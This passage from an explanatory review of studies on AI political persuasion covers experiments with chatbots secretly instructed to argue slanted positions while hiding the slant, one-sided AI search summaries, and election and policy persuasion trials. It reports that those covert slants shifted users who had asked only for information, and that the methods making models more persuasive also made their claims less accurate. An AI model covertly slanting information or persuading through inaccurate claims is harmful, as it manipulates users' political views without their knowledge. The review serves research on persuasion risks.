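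In this model, people who hold their opinions weakly move further because the equation is defined that way. The researchers chose the stubbornness values rather than measuring them in people who knew more or less about an issue. Everyone also starts with an opinion, so the simulation doesn't represent people who have none.

Röttger and colleagues asked 7,996 people to rate political proposals before and after reading a paragraph about each. AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers 1.4 points further than human ones on a 100-point scale. The advantage was 2.9 points when AI had greatly changed how the writer came across, but the study found no detectable advantage when AI had changed this little. Readers gave their second rating after a single paragraph, whereas in the simulation people keep adjusting to one another's edited posts over many rounds.

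## AI conversations and summaries on obscure subjects

Fisher and colleagues recruited 149 Democrats and 150 Republicans online and chose subjects that few people know. Participants talked to a chatbot about each subject before giving a final opinion. Between 53 and 75 per cent, depending on party and the kind of subject, said they had no prior knowledge of it. By contrast, nearly everyone who wrote about social media or the death penalty with an opinionated writing tool had already heard of the subject.

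### Four subjects and three chatbots

Each person discussed one subject that conservatives usually support and one that liberals usually support. The conservative subject was either covenant marriage or unilateralism. Covenant marriage, which three states offer, requires counselling before the wedding and makes divorce harder. Unilateralism means that a country acts abroad without considering the interests or support of others. The liberal subject was either the Lacey Act or multifamily zoning, which designates parts of a city for buildings with several homes.

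All three chatbots used OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and the software added a hidden instruction to every message a participant sent. One version was told to respond as "a radical right US Republican" and take that side on the subject, another as "a radical left US Democrat", and the third as a citizen who felt neutral about it. The instructions also required brief replies and prohibited words that would reveal the slant, such as the parties' names. The researchers had also tried "far right", but found that "radical" disguised the slant better. To check the result, they gave each version the Political Compass Test, which has 62 political questions. The neutral version declined to take a stance on 76 per cent of them, the conservative version on 6 per cent and the liberal version on none.

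Participants could send between three and twenty messages, and sent five on average. After asking what the subject was, many asked for its pros and cons or for a fact, such as how many states offer covenant marriages. Only about 6 per cent asked what the chatbot thought, so most people received the chatbot's slant when they had asked for information.

One Republican first agreed with a statement in favour of multifamily zoning, then asked the conservative chatbot what the term meant. After two replies, the participant still leaned towards support, reasoning that people who could not afford to buy a home could rent one. The chatbot then raised traffic, overcrowding, falling property values and the character of neighbourhoods. The participant thanked it for points they had not considered, and ended up strongly disagreeing with the statement. Their first answer looks like the guesses people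 make about obscure laws from the name alone. By the end they had reasons for their opinion, but the chatbot had supplied all the reasons against the zoning.

### Results by party

The researchers compared each slanted chatbot with the neutral one, separately for Democrats and Republicans. They used ordinal logistic regression, a method for outcomes that come in ordered steps. Its coefficients are logarithms of odds ratios, so a coefficient of 1.44 for the conservative chatbot means that the odds of moving at least a given distance in the conservative direction were $e^{1.44}$, or about 4.2, times as high as with the neutral chatbot. If a quarter of the people who talked to the neutral chatbot moved that far, about 58 per cent of those who talked to the conservative one would have. Negative coefficients mean a shift in the liberal direction.

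| Subject | Participants | Liberal chatbot | Conservative chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant marriage or unilateralism | Democrats | −0.85 | 0.98 |
| Covenant marriage or unilateralism | Republicans | −0.79 | 0.19 (not significant) |
| Lacey Act or multifamily zoning | Democrats | 0.01 (not significant) | 1.44 |
| Lacey Act or multifamily zoning | Republicans | 0.20 (not significant) | 1.42 |

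The control group also got an explanation of the subject, so the five significant coefficients reflect the slant. The results were similar among participants who said they had no prior knowledge, although one of the five coefficients was not significant in that smaller group.

People also moved towards the other party's side. The conservative chatbot shifted Democrats on all the subjects, and on the Lacey Act and zoning it shifted them as much as it shifted Republicans. Zaller's model predicts little resistance here, because few participants would have known where their party stood on the Lacey Act. The chatbots could not tell them, because the instructions banned any mention of the parties. These shifts count against the idea that party supporters need to learn their party's position before their opinions move much, though some participants may have guessed that position from the arguments.

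### The comparisons that found no effect

Republicans who discussed covenant marriage or unilateralism with the conservative chatbot ended up no more conservative than those who used the neutral one. Fisher and colleagues suggest a ceiling effect, in which these Republicans already agreed too strongly to move much. That can't be the whole explanation, because about half of the Republicans said they had no prior knowledge of the conservative subject. On average, Republicans who got only a neutral account of these subjects also moved towards supporting them, while Democrats moved against them. Many participants evidently had values they could apply once they knew what the subject was, so the conservative chatbot may have had little to add for Republicans.

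The researchers had not expected the neutral chatbot to move both parties in the liberal direction on the Lacey Act and multifamily zoning. They think Republicans may have responded to something other than the aspect that makes each position "liberal". The Lacey Act, for example, imposes criminal penalties, which may appeal to conservatives. Politicians had not told their supporters which aspect of these subjects matters, as they do on well-known issues.

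The neutral chatbot may also have had a liberal slant, since a chatbot that refuses to take sides on a questionnaire could still describe a law in a slanted way. But a general liberal slant would not explain why Republicans became more supportive of covenant marriage after talking to the same chatbot. The wording of the statements may have contributed too. Participants had to say whether they supported keeping the Lacey Act, and someone who has just learned what it bans has an obvious reason to say yes.

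Whatever the cause, the neutral chatbot left the liberal one little room to shift opinions further. In a pilot study, five Republicans who discussed a liberal subject with the neutral chatbot averaged 2.2 afterwards on a scale from −3 to 3, where 3 was the most liberal answer. Five people are too few to rely on, but the result fits the researchers' explanation.

The neutral chatbot's effect also changes how to read the two largest coefficients in the table. If the neutral chatbot raised support for the Lacey Act by 1.5 steps and the conservative chatbot left support unchanged, the regression would still show a large conservative effect, even though the conservative chatbot had only prevented a favourable opinion from forming. Distinguishing this from an actual drop in support would require a group that answered the question twice without any conversation, which the experiment did not have.

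### Noticing the slant

In each party, 54 per cent of participants who used a slanted chatbot later said it was probably or definitely biased. Fisher and colleagues found no sign that noticing the slant protected participants from persuasion, but weak evidence that knowing about AI did. That evidence was a coefficient of −0.79 on the conservative subjects for Democrats who rated their knowledge of AI above average.

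Neither finding is informative about resistance, so the experiment leaves open whether people can protect themselves on a subject they know little about. The regressions do not let the effects of noticing and AI knowledge vary with the chatbot's slant. The −0.79 therefore means that Democrats who knew more about AI moved further in the liberal direction across all three chatbots, including the liberal one. The null result for noticing could hide resistance, because people who noticed and resisted the liberal chatbot would end up more conservative than others, while those who noticed and resisted the conservative chatbot would end up more liberal. The two effects would largely cancel out in a single coefficient.

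### Summaries of two protests

A slanted account of an obscure subject can also change opinions about a more familiar one. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026), 1,912 Americans read summaries of two events that most of them had probably never heard of. The first was the Seattle General Strike of February 1919, when 65,000 workers stopped work for several days. The second was a 1968 campaign by the Third World Liberation Front, a group of student organisations, for university courses on the histories and cultures of students of colour.

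Some participants read text from Wikipedia, and the rest read summaries by GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, in one of three versions. For the default version, the researchers told the model only to act as a historian and teacher. For the other two, they gave it a set of liberal or conservative opinions from survey data to adopt. All three versions were factually accurate, so they differed in emphasis and wording.

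The researchers then asked about related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate and whether teaching should advance social justice. They scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal) and averaged them across the two events. Readers of Wikipedia scored 3.47, readers of the default summaries 3.57, readers of the liberal summaries 3.67 and readers of the conservative summaries 3.36. Compared with Wikipedia, the default summaries moved opinions 0.1 points, or 0.14 standard deviations, in the liberal direction, and the deliberately liberal ones moved them about twice as far.

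The evidence for an effect is weaker for the default summaries than for the liberal ones. When Shu and colleagues analyzed liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, the liberal version had a significant effect of about 0.2 points in every group, but the default version had no significant effect in any. A further analysis gave moderate support for the default version having zero effect in each group. If that is right, the overall difference would have to come from a chance imbalance, with slightly more liberals among the people who read the default version. Alternatively, the effect may be real but too small to detect in a third of the sample.

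GPT-4o also tended to give a liberal framing to its summaries of many events similar to these two, even without the instruction to act as a historian. AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias*, a press release about the study, calls the effects "modest" but suggests that they could compound for people who often ask chatbots for facts. The experiment did not test this, since each participant read two summaries and gave opinions once.

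Many readers will have had views on strikes for years, even though these particular events may have been obscure, so this was not a study of people without opinions. Shu and colleagues do not report in their main text how familiar people were with either event. Unfamiliarity could still matter, because someone who has never heard of the Seattle strike can't tell what a summary has left out. Conservatives moved about as far as liberals did after reading the liberal version. The conservative version had a significant effect only on conservatives.

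### Issues on which opinions seemed less fixed

Other researchers have chosen less-discussed issues because they wanted messages to have an effect. In 2024 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published an early study in which people rated a claim, read an argument for it and then rated the claim again. The study focused on "complex and emerging issues" such as online content moderation and ethical rules for space exploration. According to MediaPost, the researchers assumed that opinions on these issues would be more malleable because the public had discussed them less. Axios' *Anthropic says its AI models are as persuasive as humans* (2024) pointed out that, because of this choice, the study could not show how AI would affect the most contentious debates in an election year.

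*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) used four policy claims drawn at random from Anthropic's collection. The claims were that geoengineering (deliberate intervention in the climate) is too risky to consider, that importing drugs endangers safety controls and the American drug industry, that college athletes should receive salaries, and that social media platforms should be liable for users' harmful posts. GPT-4o wrote a message of about 100 words supporting each claim, with statistics and a quotation from an expert, and the researchers corrected the messages' factual errors by hand.

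Each of the 1,601 participants read one message. The researchers told some that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. Agreement with the claim rose by an average of 9.74 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Label on the message | Change in agreement | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Expert AI model | 9.44 | 7.96 |
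| Human policy expert | 10.73 | 8.29 |
| None | 9.35 | 6.79 |

Labelling the message as written by an AI or by a human made no significant difference to how much it persuaded people. The message moved people about 1 point less with an AI label than with a human one, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 2.89 points less to 0.80 points more. Most participants believed the labels, so disbelief does not explain the result. Only older participants clearly moved less when they thought an AI had written the message.

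According to the elaboration likelihood model, people who know little about an issue should rely on cues such as the author's expertise, so one might expect the labels to have had a larger effect. But every message quoted an expert, whatever its label, so readers looking for such a cue would have found one in the text. Both labels also described the author as an expert, and Gallegos and colleagues accept that a plainer or more sceptical label might have worked differently.

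Every participant read a message, so the rise of nearly 10 points is a before-and-after change, not a measured persuasive effect. Random answers alone would not produce an average rise this large, but some participants may have guessed what the researchers hoped to see. The second questionnaire also reminded participants of their earlier answers, which could have encouraged some to adjust them and others to stay consistent.

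People who began with a lower opinion of the claim moved slightly further. In regressions from Gallegos and colleagues' 2025 preprint, a participant who started 10 points lower finished 8.3 points lower, and so moved 1.7 points more. The Bayesian model predicts this kind of pattern, but random error in the first answer or the upper limit of the scale would also produce it.

These four issues are less obscure than the Lacey Act. Many Americans must already have had an opinion on paying college athletes, or at least on social media in general. Gallegos and colleagues call the issues "lesser-discussed" and chose them because they expected people with weak attitudes to be more receptive. They also asked participants how much they knew about the issue, but used the answers only to test whether the labels' effect depended on prior knowledge. The data are public, so other researchers could check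 whether people who knew little changed their opinions more.

The rise of nearly 10 points cannot support the assumption behind the choice of issues, that people with weak attitudes are easier to persuade. It is consistent with that assumption, but the same kind of message might have raised agreement just as much on abortion or gun control. The older persuasion research that avoided strong attitudes also lacked a comparison with issues like these.

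### Dividing a city's budget

Fisher and colleagues came closest to including a familiar subject with a second task, in which the same 299 people played a city mayor and divided spare money among schools, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. They proposed a split, received comments on it from a liberal, conservative or neutral chatbot, discussed it and made a final decision.

Between their first and final proposals, Democrats who consulted the conservative chatbot moved about 8 per cent of the money from schools and welfare to public safety and veterans, and Republicans who consulted the liberal chatbot moved about 8 per cent the other way. Compared with the neutral chatbot, the Democrats' shifts were clear for schools and veterans, and the Republicans' for schools and safety. The slanted chatbots used much the same persuasion techniques as the neutral one, according to GPT-4's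 classification of the conversations, but they stressed different considerations. For example, the conservative chatbot mentioned security and defence more often, and the liberal one fairness and equality.

So the chatbots also influenced people on subjects they knew well. The size of these shifts can't be compared with those on covenant marriage and the Lacey Act, because one set was measured in percentages of a budget and the other in steps of agreement. The conversations also differed. In the budget task, every participant got advice on their own proposal, and 48 per cent asked for the chatbot's opinion, compared with about 6 per cent when the subject was obscure.

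People may also lack firm prior opinions on familiar subjects. Someone may have cared about schools all her life but never considered whether they should get 25 or 30 per cent of a city's spare money. If she first says 25 and a chatbot suggests 30, she can agree without giving up anything she believed. Her first figure may have been almost as arbitrary as an answer about a law she had never heard of.

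A fair comparison would put the same people through the same kind of conversation about an obscure issue and a well-known one, and measure their agreement the same way after each. None of these experiments did that. They show that AI can shape people's views on issues they had little or no opinion about, but not that it shapes those views more than it would on familiar issues.

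## AI conversations on well-known issues and candidates

By the autumn of 2024, nearly every American voter had an opinion of Donald Trump, and most had one of Kamala Harris. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had 2,306 Americans talk to an AI that argued for one of the two. They repeated the experiment with 1,530 people for Canada's 2025 federal election and 2,118 for Poland's presidential election that year. Most participants already preferred one candidate, so an AI arguing for the other had to overcome an existing view.

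### Three elections

Participants placed themselves between the two leading candidates on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after talking to the AI. They discussed the policy issue that mattered most to them or, for some American participants, the personal quality they most wanted in a candidate. They knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025).

The main results compare people who talked to one AI with people who talked to its rival:

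| Election | Gap between the two groups, in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 2.9 | 2.0 to 3.7 |
| Canada, 2025 | 10.0 | 7.5 to 12.6 |
| Poland, 2025 | 9.9 | 6.7 to 13.2 |

Each AI's own effect was only about half the size of these figures. In Canada, people who talked to the AI arguing for Mark Carney moved 4.6 points towards him, and those who talked to the one arguing for Pierre Poilievre moved 5.2 points the other way. In Poland, the shift was 5.2 points in each direction.

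Voting intentions changed too. The share of Americans who said they would vote for Harris was 3.1 percentage points higher after talking to an AI that argued for her than after talking to one that argued for Trump. The equivalent difference for Carney was 8.4 points.

### Why Americans moved less

In the *Peer Review File*, which contains the referees' reports and the researchers' replies, Lin and colleagues suggest that the AI's facts added little because Americans had already heard a great deal about Trump, and to a lesser extent about Harris. This possible explanation relies on pretreatment (earlier exposure to similar information), not on weak attitudes. Canadians and Poles had attitudes too, but they may have had more left to learn.

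American preferences were steadier. In the United States, people's earlier answers and the type of conversation they had accounted for 94 per cent of the variation in their later answers, compared with just under 80 per cent in Canada and Poland. But American preferences were also more spread out, which by itself raises this percentage, as in Achen's formula.

The AI for Carney did no better than the AI for Poilievre, although Carney had entered electoral politics only that year and Poilievre had sat in parliament for two decades. This is only weak evidence against the idea that AI is more persuasive about candidates people have had less exposure to, because the AI for Carney could also talk about Poilievre.

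The choice of model is a poor explanation for the gap between countries. Lin and colleagues randomly assigned Canadians to one of three models and Poles to one of two, and found no significant difference in how persuasive the models were. In Canada, the GPT model alone produced a gap of 11 points.

The design also accounts for a little of the difference between the American and Canadian effects. Conversations about personal qualities were less persuasive than those about policy, with a gap of about 1.9 points compared with 3.8. But even when only the policy conversations are counted, the American effect is well under half of the Canadian one.

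One referee asked whether the number of parties or the level of polarisation might matter. The Polish experiment partly tests whether the number of parties does, because participants said how they would vote both in the first round, with many candidates, and in a runoff between two. The AI for Karol Nawrocki raised his support by 6.3 percentage points in the first round and 13.3 in the runoff, compared with the rival AI. The AI for Rafał Trzaskowski raised his by 9.5 and 11.4 points. A choice between two candidates therefore does not in itself make people hard to persuade, although Americans may be more attached to their parties than Poles are.

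A smaller experiment in Massachusetts makes country and timing less likely explanations. In the week before the 2024 election, Lin and colleagues had about 500 people discuss a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Among the 193 without an extreme opinion, those who talked to an AI arguing for the measure ended up 22.7 points more supportive than those whose AI argued against it. Strong opponents ended up 14.8 points more supportive than a control group, and strong supporters ended up 5.6 points less supportive.

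So Americans' opinions can change a lot even days before an election. But the psychedelics measure was less familiar than Trump and also had no party label, the same problem that made ballot measures hard to interpret in the campaign experiments. Either previous exposure or partisan loyalty could explain the small effect in the presidential race. Trump is probably the worst candidate for separating these explanations, since he is both extremely well known and extremely divisive.

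### Hundreds of British issues

People are easier to persuade about political issues than about presidential candidates, at least in Britain. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with statements about an issue from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation averaging nine minutes. The control group had no persuasive conversation.

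When the researchers told the models only to be as persuasive as possible, the average effect was 8.3 points. It rose to 10.6 when they told the models to focus on facts and evidence. The most persuasive model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, had an effect of 11.8 points, compared with 8.6 for an August 2024 version. The two versions were thought to be the same size, so the difference probably came from how OpenAI trained them after the initial stage. A tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added only about 1.6 points on average.

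Some of the 707 issues must have been new to many participants, so these averages describe British political issues in general and can't show what happens when everyone already has a firm view.

A conversation with GPT-4o also moved people 2.9 points further than a 200-word message by the same model, an increase of 41 per cent. But in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that on controversial American issues, neither interactive messages nor messages tailored to the reader were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Tailoring made little difference in the British experiments either, adding less than half a point.

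### Debaters, canvassers and advertisements

More recent models are at least as persuasive. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people in Britain discussed one of ten policy positions by text with an AI or a human, without being told which. The control group chatted with an AI about something other than politics. The first two experiments gave these effects, except for the canvassers, who took part in a third:

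| Persuader | Effect in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly recruited people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | 13.9 |

The debaters included four world champions, and all the humans on this list except the randomly recruited people could win up to £1,000. Among participants who had opposed the position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human. Some would probably have switched sides without any persuasion, but that would not explain why more switched after talking to an AI.

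The 13.9 points may overstate how persuasive AI is on a typical political issue. The researchers let the human debaters choose the positions they expected to argue most persuasively, to give them their best chance. The AI then argued for the same positions.

In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models on two issues that Americans have argued about for years. In their first experiment, AI argued either that illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower college fees that states charge residents, or against raising the federal minimum wage from $7.25 an hour to $15. The researchers then counted how many people took the AI's side.

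On college fees, the AI conversations raised that share by 20.3 percentage points compared with an unrelated video, and a campaign advertisement of 30 to 60 seconds raised it by 13.5. On the minimum wage, the AI conversations raised it by 13.6 points. A technical fault had replaced the minimum-wage advertisement with a blank page, so the researchers estimated its effect at 5.9 points by adjusting results from an earlier study to match the new participants. The AI had more time to make its case than the advertisement did, and in a typical conversation it wrote 614 words, several times what a speaker can say in a minute.

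The advertisement on college fees had a far larger effect than the 2020 presidential advertisements in the Swayable archive, which averaged 0.8 points. The studies are too different for an exact comparison, but a gap this large suggests that opinions of presidential candidates are hard to change, whether a human or an AI delivers the message.

In the second experiment, the AI always argued against the participant's stated view. Its average effect ranged from 11.8 percentage points for Grok 4 to 18.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the question that determined which side the AI took had no neutral option, so people with no opinion on college fees for immigrants had to pick a side and were counted as supporters or opponents. Some participants who seemed to change their minds may have had no opinion to begin with.

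### Does more information persuade more?

If AI persuades by telling people things they did not know, it can move people whether or not they already have an attitude. Lin and colleagues tested whether AI persuades this way by instructing it not to use facts and evidence. The gap between the rival AIs fell from 10.0 points to 4.2 in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland.

However, the instruction also banned "rationality", critical thinking and counterevidence, and a referee called it "extremely lobotomizing". Nawrocki's own supporters moved 3.3 points towards his opponent after talking to the pro-Nawrocki AI that was barred from using facts, so this AI may simply have been a bad advocate.

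Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) counted the fact-checkable claims in more than 91,000 conversations. Across persuasion strategies, each additional claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. The correlation between the number of claims and the effect averaged 0.76, but the interval ran from 0.05 to 0.99 because there were only eight strategies. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use information, compared with fewer than 10 under the other instructions. The claims did not need to be true to persuade, and the training methods and instructions that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

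The 2026 experiments with debaters changed the amount of information more directly. The AI normally wrote 294-word replies almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to similar lengths and speeds, it made 12 claims per conversation, down from about 37. It also became 4.2 points less persuasive, which made it as persuasive as the coached debaters.

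This supports the information explanation, but the restricted AI was also slower and less wordy. The number of claims can't fully explain the results either. Coaching led the debaters to make 1.6 more claims per conversation, an increase of 54 per cent, which implies that they made only four or five in total, yet they matched an AI that made 12.

Chen and colleagues found no overall benefit from telling models to use information, even though they borrowed the instruction from Hackenburg and colleagues. The instruction made the Claude and Grok models more persuasive but OpenAI's models less persuasive, with GPT-5's effect falling from 20.4 percentage points to 11.0. Conversations that cited more sources and numbers did not change people's attitudes more. Attitudes changed most in conversations where the AI suggested an action, such as signing a petition.

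The causation in that last result may be reversed, because an AI is more likely to propose signing a petition to someone who already seems convinced. It may also cite more statistics when someone resists, which would hide any benefit the statistics had. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this problem. The randomised instruction avoids it, so its failure is the better evidence against a simple rule that more facts persuade more.

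An AI that can make many different arguments may also weaken the effect of pretreatment. Someone who has followed the minimum-wage debate for years has heard the usual points about jobs and prices, but an AI that makes 37 claims in 15 minutes will probably include some that are new to them. A 30-second advertisement can fit only the most familiar ones. This is a guess, because none of these studies recorded which claims participants had heard before.

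### Committed believers in conspiracy theories

In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories. This result is hard to explain if AI persuades people because their views are weak. In the *Peer Review File*, Lin and colleagues, who include all three, describe the conversations as surprisingly effective even among apparently entrenched believers, and attribute this to the facts and evidence the AI supplied.

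They give the size of the effect only by comparison, and the comparisons conflict. They call it similar to the effects in Canada and Poland, but also "an order of magnitude larger" than the effect in the United States. The Canadian and Polish effects were only about three and a half times the American one.

Even without an exact size, the result rules out the claim that AI can move only people with weak priors, though weak priors may still help. A committed believer can move a long way because he starts far from the evidence, like the opponent in the Bayesian example. He may also know a lot about his theory but never have heard a detailed answer to the evidence he finds convincing. In that respect he is more like the Canadians than the Americans who had spent years hearing about Trump.

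Believing that something happened also differs from evaluating a policy. Someone can give up a false belief after learning one decisive fact, but few facts settle on their own whether the minimum wage should be $15.

### Obscure and well-known subjects side by side

Putting these results next to the ones on obscure and less-discussed subjects shows how little the experiments have in common:

| Study and subject | Effect | Scale | Comparison | AI |
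|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher and colleagues: Lacey Act or zoning | Odds of a given conservative shift about 4 times as high | Steps of agreement | Neutral chatbot on the same subject | GPT-3.5 |
| Shu and colleagues: two little-known protests | 0.1 (default), 0.2 (liberal) | 1 to 5, on related issues | Wikipedia | GPT-4o |
| Gallegos and colleagues: four less-discussed policies | 9.7 | 0 to 100 | Same people beforehand | GPT-4o |
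| Lin and colleagues: psychedelics measure, people without extreme views | 22.7 | 0 to 100 | AI for the other side | GPT-4o and others |
| Lin and colleagues: Harris and Trump | 2.9 | 0 to 100 | AI for the other side | GPT-4o and others |
| Lin and colleagues: Canada and Poland | 10.0 and 9.9 | 0 to 100 | AI for the other side | GPT, DeepSeek; Llama in Canada only |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025): 707 British issues | 8.3 (basic instruction), 10.6 (information) | 0 to 100 | No persuasive conversation | 19 models |
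| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026): ten British policies | 13.9 | 0 to 100 | Chat unrelated to politics | Several leading models |
| Chen and colleagues: college fees and minimum wage | 20.3 and 13.6 | Percentage taking the AI's side | Unrelated video or blank page | Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1, Grok 4 |

Differences between the rows mostly reflect differences in method. Lin and colleagues' figures for the elections and the psychedelics measure combine the effects of two AIs arguing for opposite sides, so they need to be halved before they are compared with the British figures. Most of the other figures include the effect of learning about the subject, but the figure for the Lacey Act and zoning largely excludes it.

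A change in the percentage of supporters can't be compared directly with a change in points on a scale. Suppose an AI moves each of 100 people from 45 to 55 on a scale where anything above 50 counts as support. The average rises by 10 points, but the share of supporters rises by 100 percentage points. If the same people had moved from 10 to 20, the average would have risen just as much, but the share of supporters wouldn't have changed. So we can't conclude from Chen and colleagues' 20.3 that their AI was more persuasive than the one that scored 13.9 in Britain.

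The AI also differed between studies. It wrote only brief replies about the Lacey Act and a single short message on each of the less-discussed policies, while the newest and wordiest models have been tested mainly on subjects people already knew. If people are easier to persuade on obscure subjects, this mismatch would hide some of the difference. Suspicion could instead exaggerate it, because participants in the election experiments knew that the AI was trying to persuade them and those who discussed the Lacey Act did not.

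The closest comparison is between two sets of messages written by GPT-4o, with effects measured on a 0-to-100 scale. The 200-word messages on British issues had an effect of about 7 points, inferred from how much more persuasive the conversations were. The shorter messages on four less-discussed American policies were associated with a rise of 9.7 points. This difference is consistent with the weak-prior idea, but only the British figure comes from a comparison with a control group, and four policies are too few to represent all the issues that people seldom discuss.

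## Tests within single studies of whether weak priors enlarge the effect

Comparing people who know an issue well with people who hardly know it, within the same experiment, is a better test of weak priors than comparing separate experiments. An experiment on the Lacey Act and one on the minimum wage, for example, differ in too many other ways for a comparison of their results to reveal much. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, made the within-experiment comparison with 2,004 American adults. Favourable AI summaries moved people further if they knew less about the issue, as the weak-prior idea predicts, but unfavourable summaries did not show this pattern.

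The other tests are less direct or much smaller. Their clearest pattern is that people who feel unsure are easier to persuade, whether or not they know much about the subject, but the evidence for this comes from questions of fact rather than opinion.

### Search summaries about raw milk and fluoride

Each participant saw a mock page of search results on raw milk, fluoride in drinking water, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Four of the twelve results stressed benefits, four stressed harms and four were neutral, and they appeared in random order. For about four-fifths of the participants, the researchers added a 100-word summary by GPT-4o that covered only the benefits or only the harms. Everyone then rated the practice, such as drinking raw milk, on three six-point scales like "harmful" to "beneficial", and the researchers averaged the three ratings.

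People who saw a summary of the benefits gave ratings 0.38 steps more favourable than the control group, and people who saw a summary of the harms gave ratings 0.40 steps less favourable. Each effect is about a quarter of a standard deviation. Participants also rated how familiar they were with the topic's health effects, on a scale with six steps, and Xu and colleagues calculated how much each summary's effect changed with every extra step of familiarity:

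| Outcome | Summary of benefits | Summary of harms |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude | −0.19 (p = .003) | No clear change (p = .63) |
| Intention to do it | −0.20 (p = .003) | −0.11 (p = .10) |
| Policy support | −0.09 (p = .15) | No clear change (p = .46) |

The first figure implies a large difference. Assuming the effect changes evenly along the familiarity scale, a summary of benefits that raises attitudes by 0.38 steps among people of average familiarity would raise them by about 0.76 among people two steps less familiar and not at all among people two steps more familiar. The p-value of .003 means that chance would produce a pattern this strong about three times in a thousand if familiarity made no difference.

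Xu and colleagues ran twelve such tests, including six on whether familiarity changed the effect of moving the summary from the middle of the page to the top. A cautious threshold for twelve tests is a p-value below about .004, and the two clearest results meet it. However, both come from the same participants, so they are not independent confirmations.

The harm column is harder to reconcile with the idea that weak priors enlarge the effect. Summaries of harms lower people's ratings, so if people unfamiliar with a topic were easier to persuade, the negative effect should shrink towards zero as familiarity rises, and the figures here should be positive. The figure for intentions is negative, so if anything, the summary of harms had more influence on people who knew the topic better, although that could be chance.

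### Why only the favourable summaries?

People unfamiliar with raw milk may have started out more wary of it. In the Bayesian model, the size of a shift depends on both the firmness of the prior and its distance from the message. Suppose people who know little about raw milk start at 3 on the six-step scale and people who know a lot start at 4. The summary of benefits supports a position of 5, and the summary of harms supports a position of 2. The unfamiliar group moves a quarter of the distance to the message, and the familiar group moves an eighth.

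| Group | Starting point | Shift after benefits | Shift after harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 3 | +0.50 | −0.25 |
| Familiar | 4 | +0.13 | −0.25 |

The unfamiliar group has weaker priors in both columns, but the harms move both groups equally because the familiar group starts further from the view they support. Xu and colleagues' results are therefore compatible with weak priors making people easier to move in either direction. Checking this would require knowing people's initial attitudes, but Xu and colleagues measured attitudes only once, after people saw the page. The control group's ratings would at least show whether people unfamiliar with the topic tend to be warier.

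Chance differences in the control group could also produce the asymmetry. Both columns of results use the same 396 control participants for comparison. If the familiar people among them happened to be unusually keen on raw milk and the other products, the summary of benefits would seem to have little effect on familiar people, and the summary of harms would seem to have a large one.

Comparing readers of the two summaries directly avoids this problem. The gap in their intentions narrows by 0.09 steps (0.20 − 0.11) for each extra step of familiarity. This narrowing is expected if weak priors enlarge the effect, but it is less than half of the original 0.20. A rough calculation from the published p-values suggests that chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in ten.

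The results for general trust in AI were more consistent. For each extra step of trust, the summary of benefits raised intentions by a further 0.22 steps and the summary of harms lowered them by a further 0.16. Higher levels of trust were associated with larger shifts in both directions, as one would expect if trust makes people easier to persuade. Trust might also explain part of the result for familiarity, if people who know little about a topic tend to trust AI more.

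Another difficulty is that the researchers asked about familiarity after people had seen the page, because asking beforehand might have drawn attention to the topic. Someone who reads a surprising claim about raw milk may realise how little she knew and rate herself as unfamiliar. If surprising claims are also more persuasive, people who were persuaded will end up in the unfamiliar group, and familiarity will seem to matter even if prior knowledge made no difference. Conversely, someone who has absorbed the summary may feel that he knows the topic well, which would hide a real effect of weak priors.

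Xu and colleagues suggest that their result arose because people who knew little treated the summary as new information. However, the summaries contained only information from the twelve results, which the control group could also read. People spent about as long on the page with a summary as without one. A summary may still have helped people take in facts they would otherwise have skimmed past, but only the facts on one side. Someone who already knew the other side would more easily notice what was missing.

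The experiment is moderate evidence that favourable summaries have more influence on people who know little about a topic, but it does not establish this for one-sided summaries in general.

### People with no prior knowledge

Fisher and colleagues got similar results when they looked only at participants with no prior knowledge of the Lacey Act and the other obscure subjects. They conclude that slanted chatbots influence how people form opinions as well as how they change them. That conclusion is reasonable, since these participants moved towards the chatbot's side. But the result does not show whether they moved further than people with some prior knowledge.

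If the effect is the same among participants with no knowledge of the issue as in the full sample, this might suggest that knowledge made no difference. For example, if 60 of 100 participants have no knowledge and their average shift matches that of all 100, the other 40 must have moved just as far on average.

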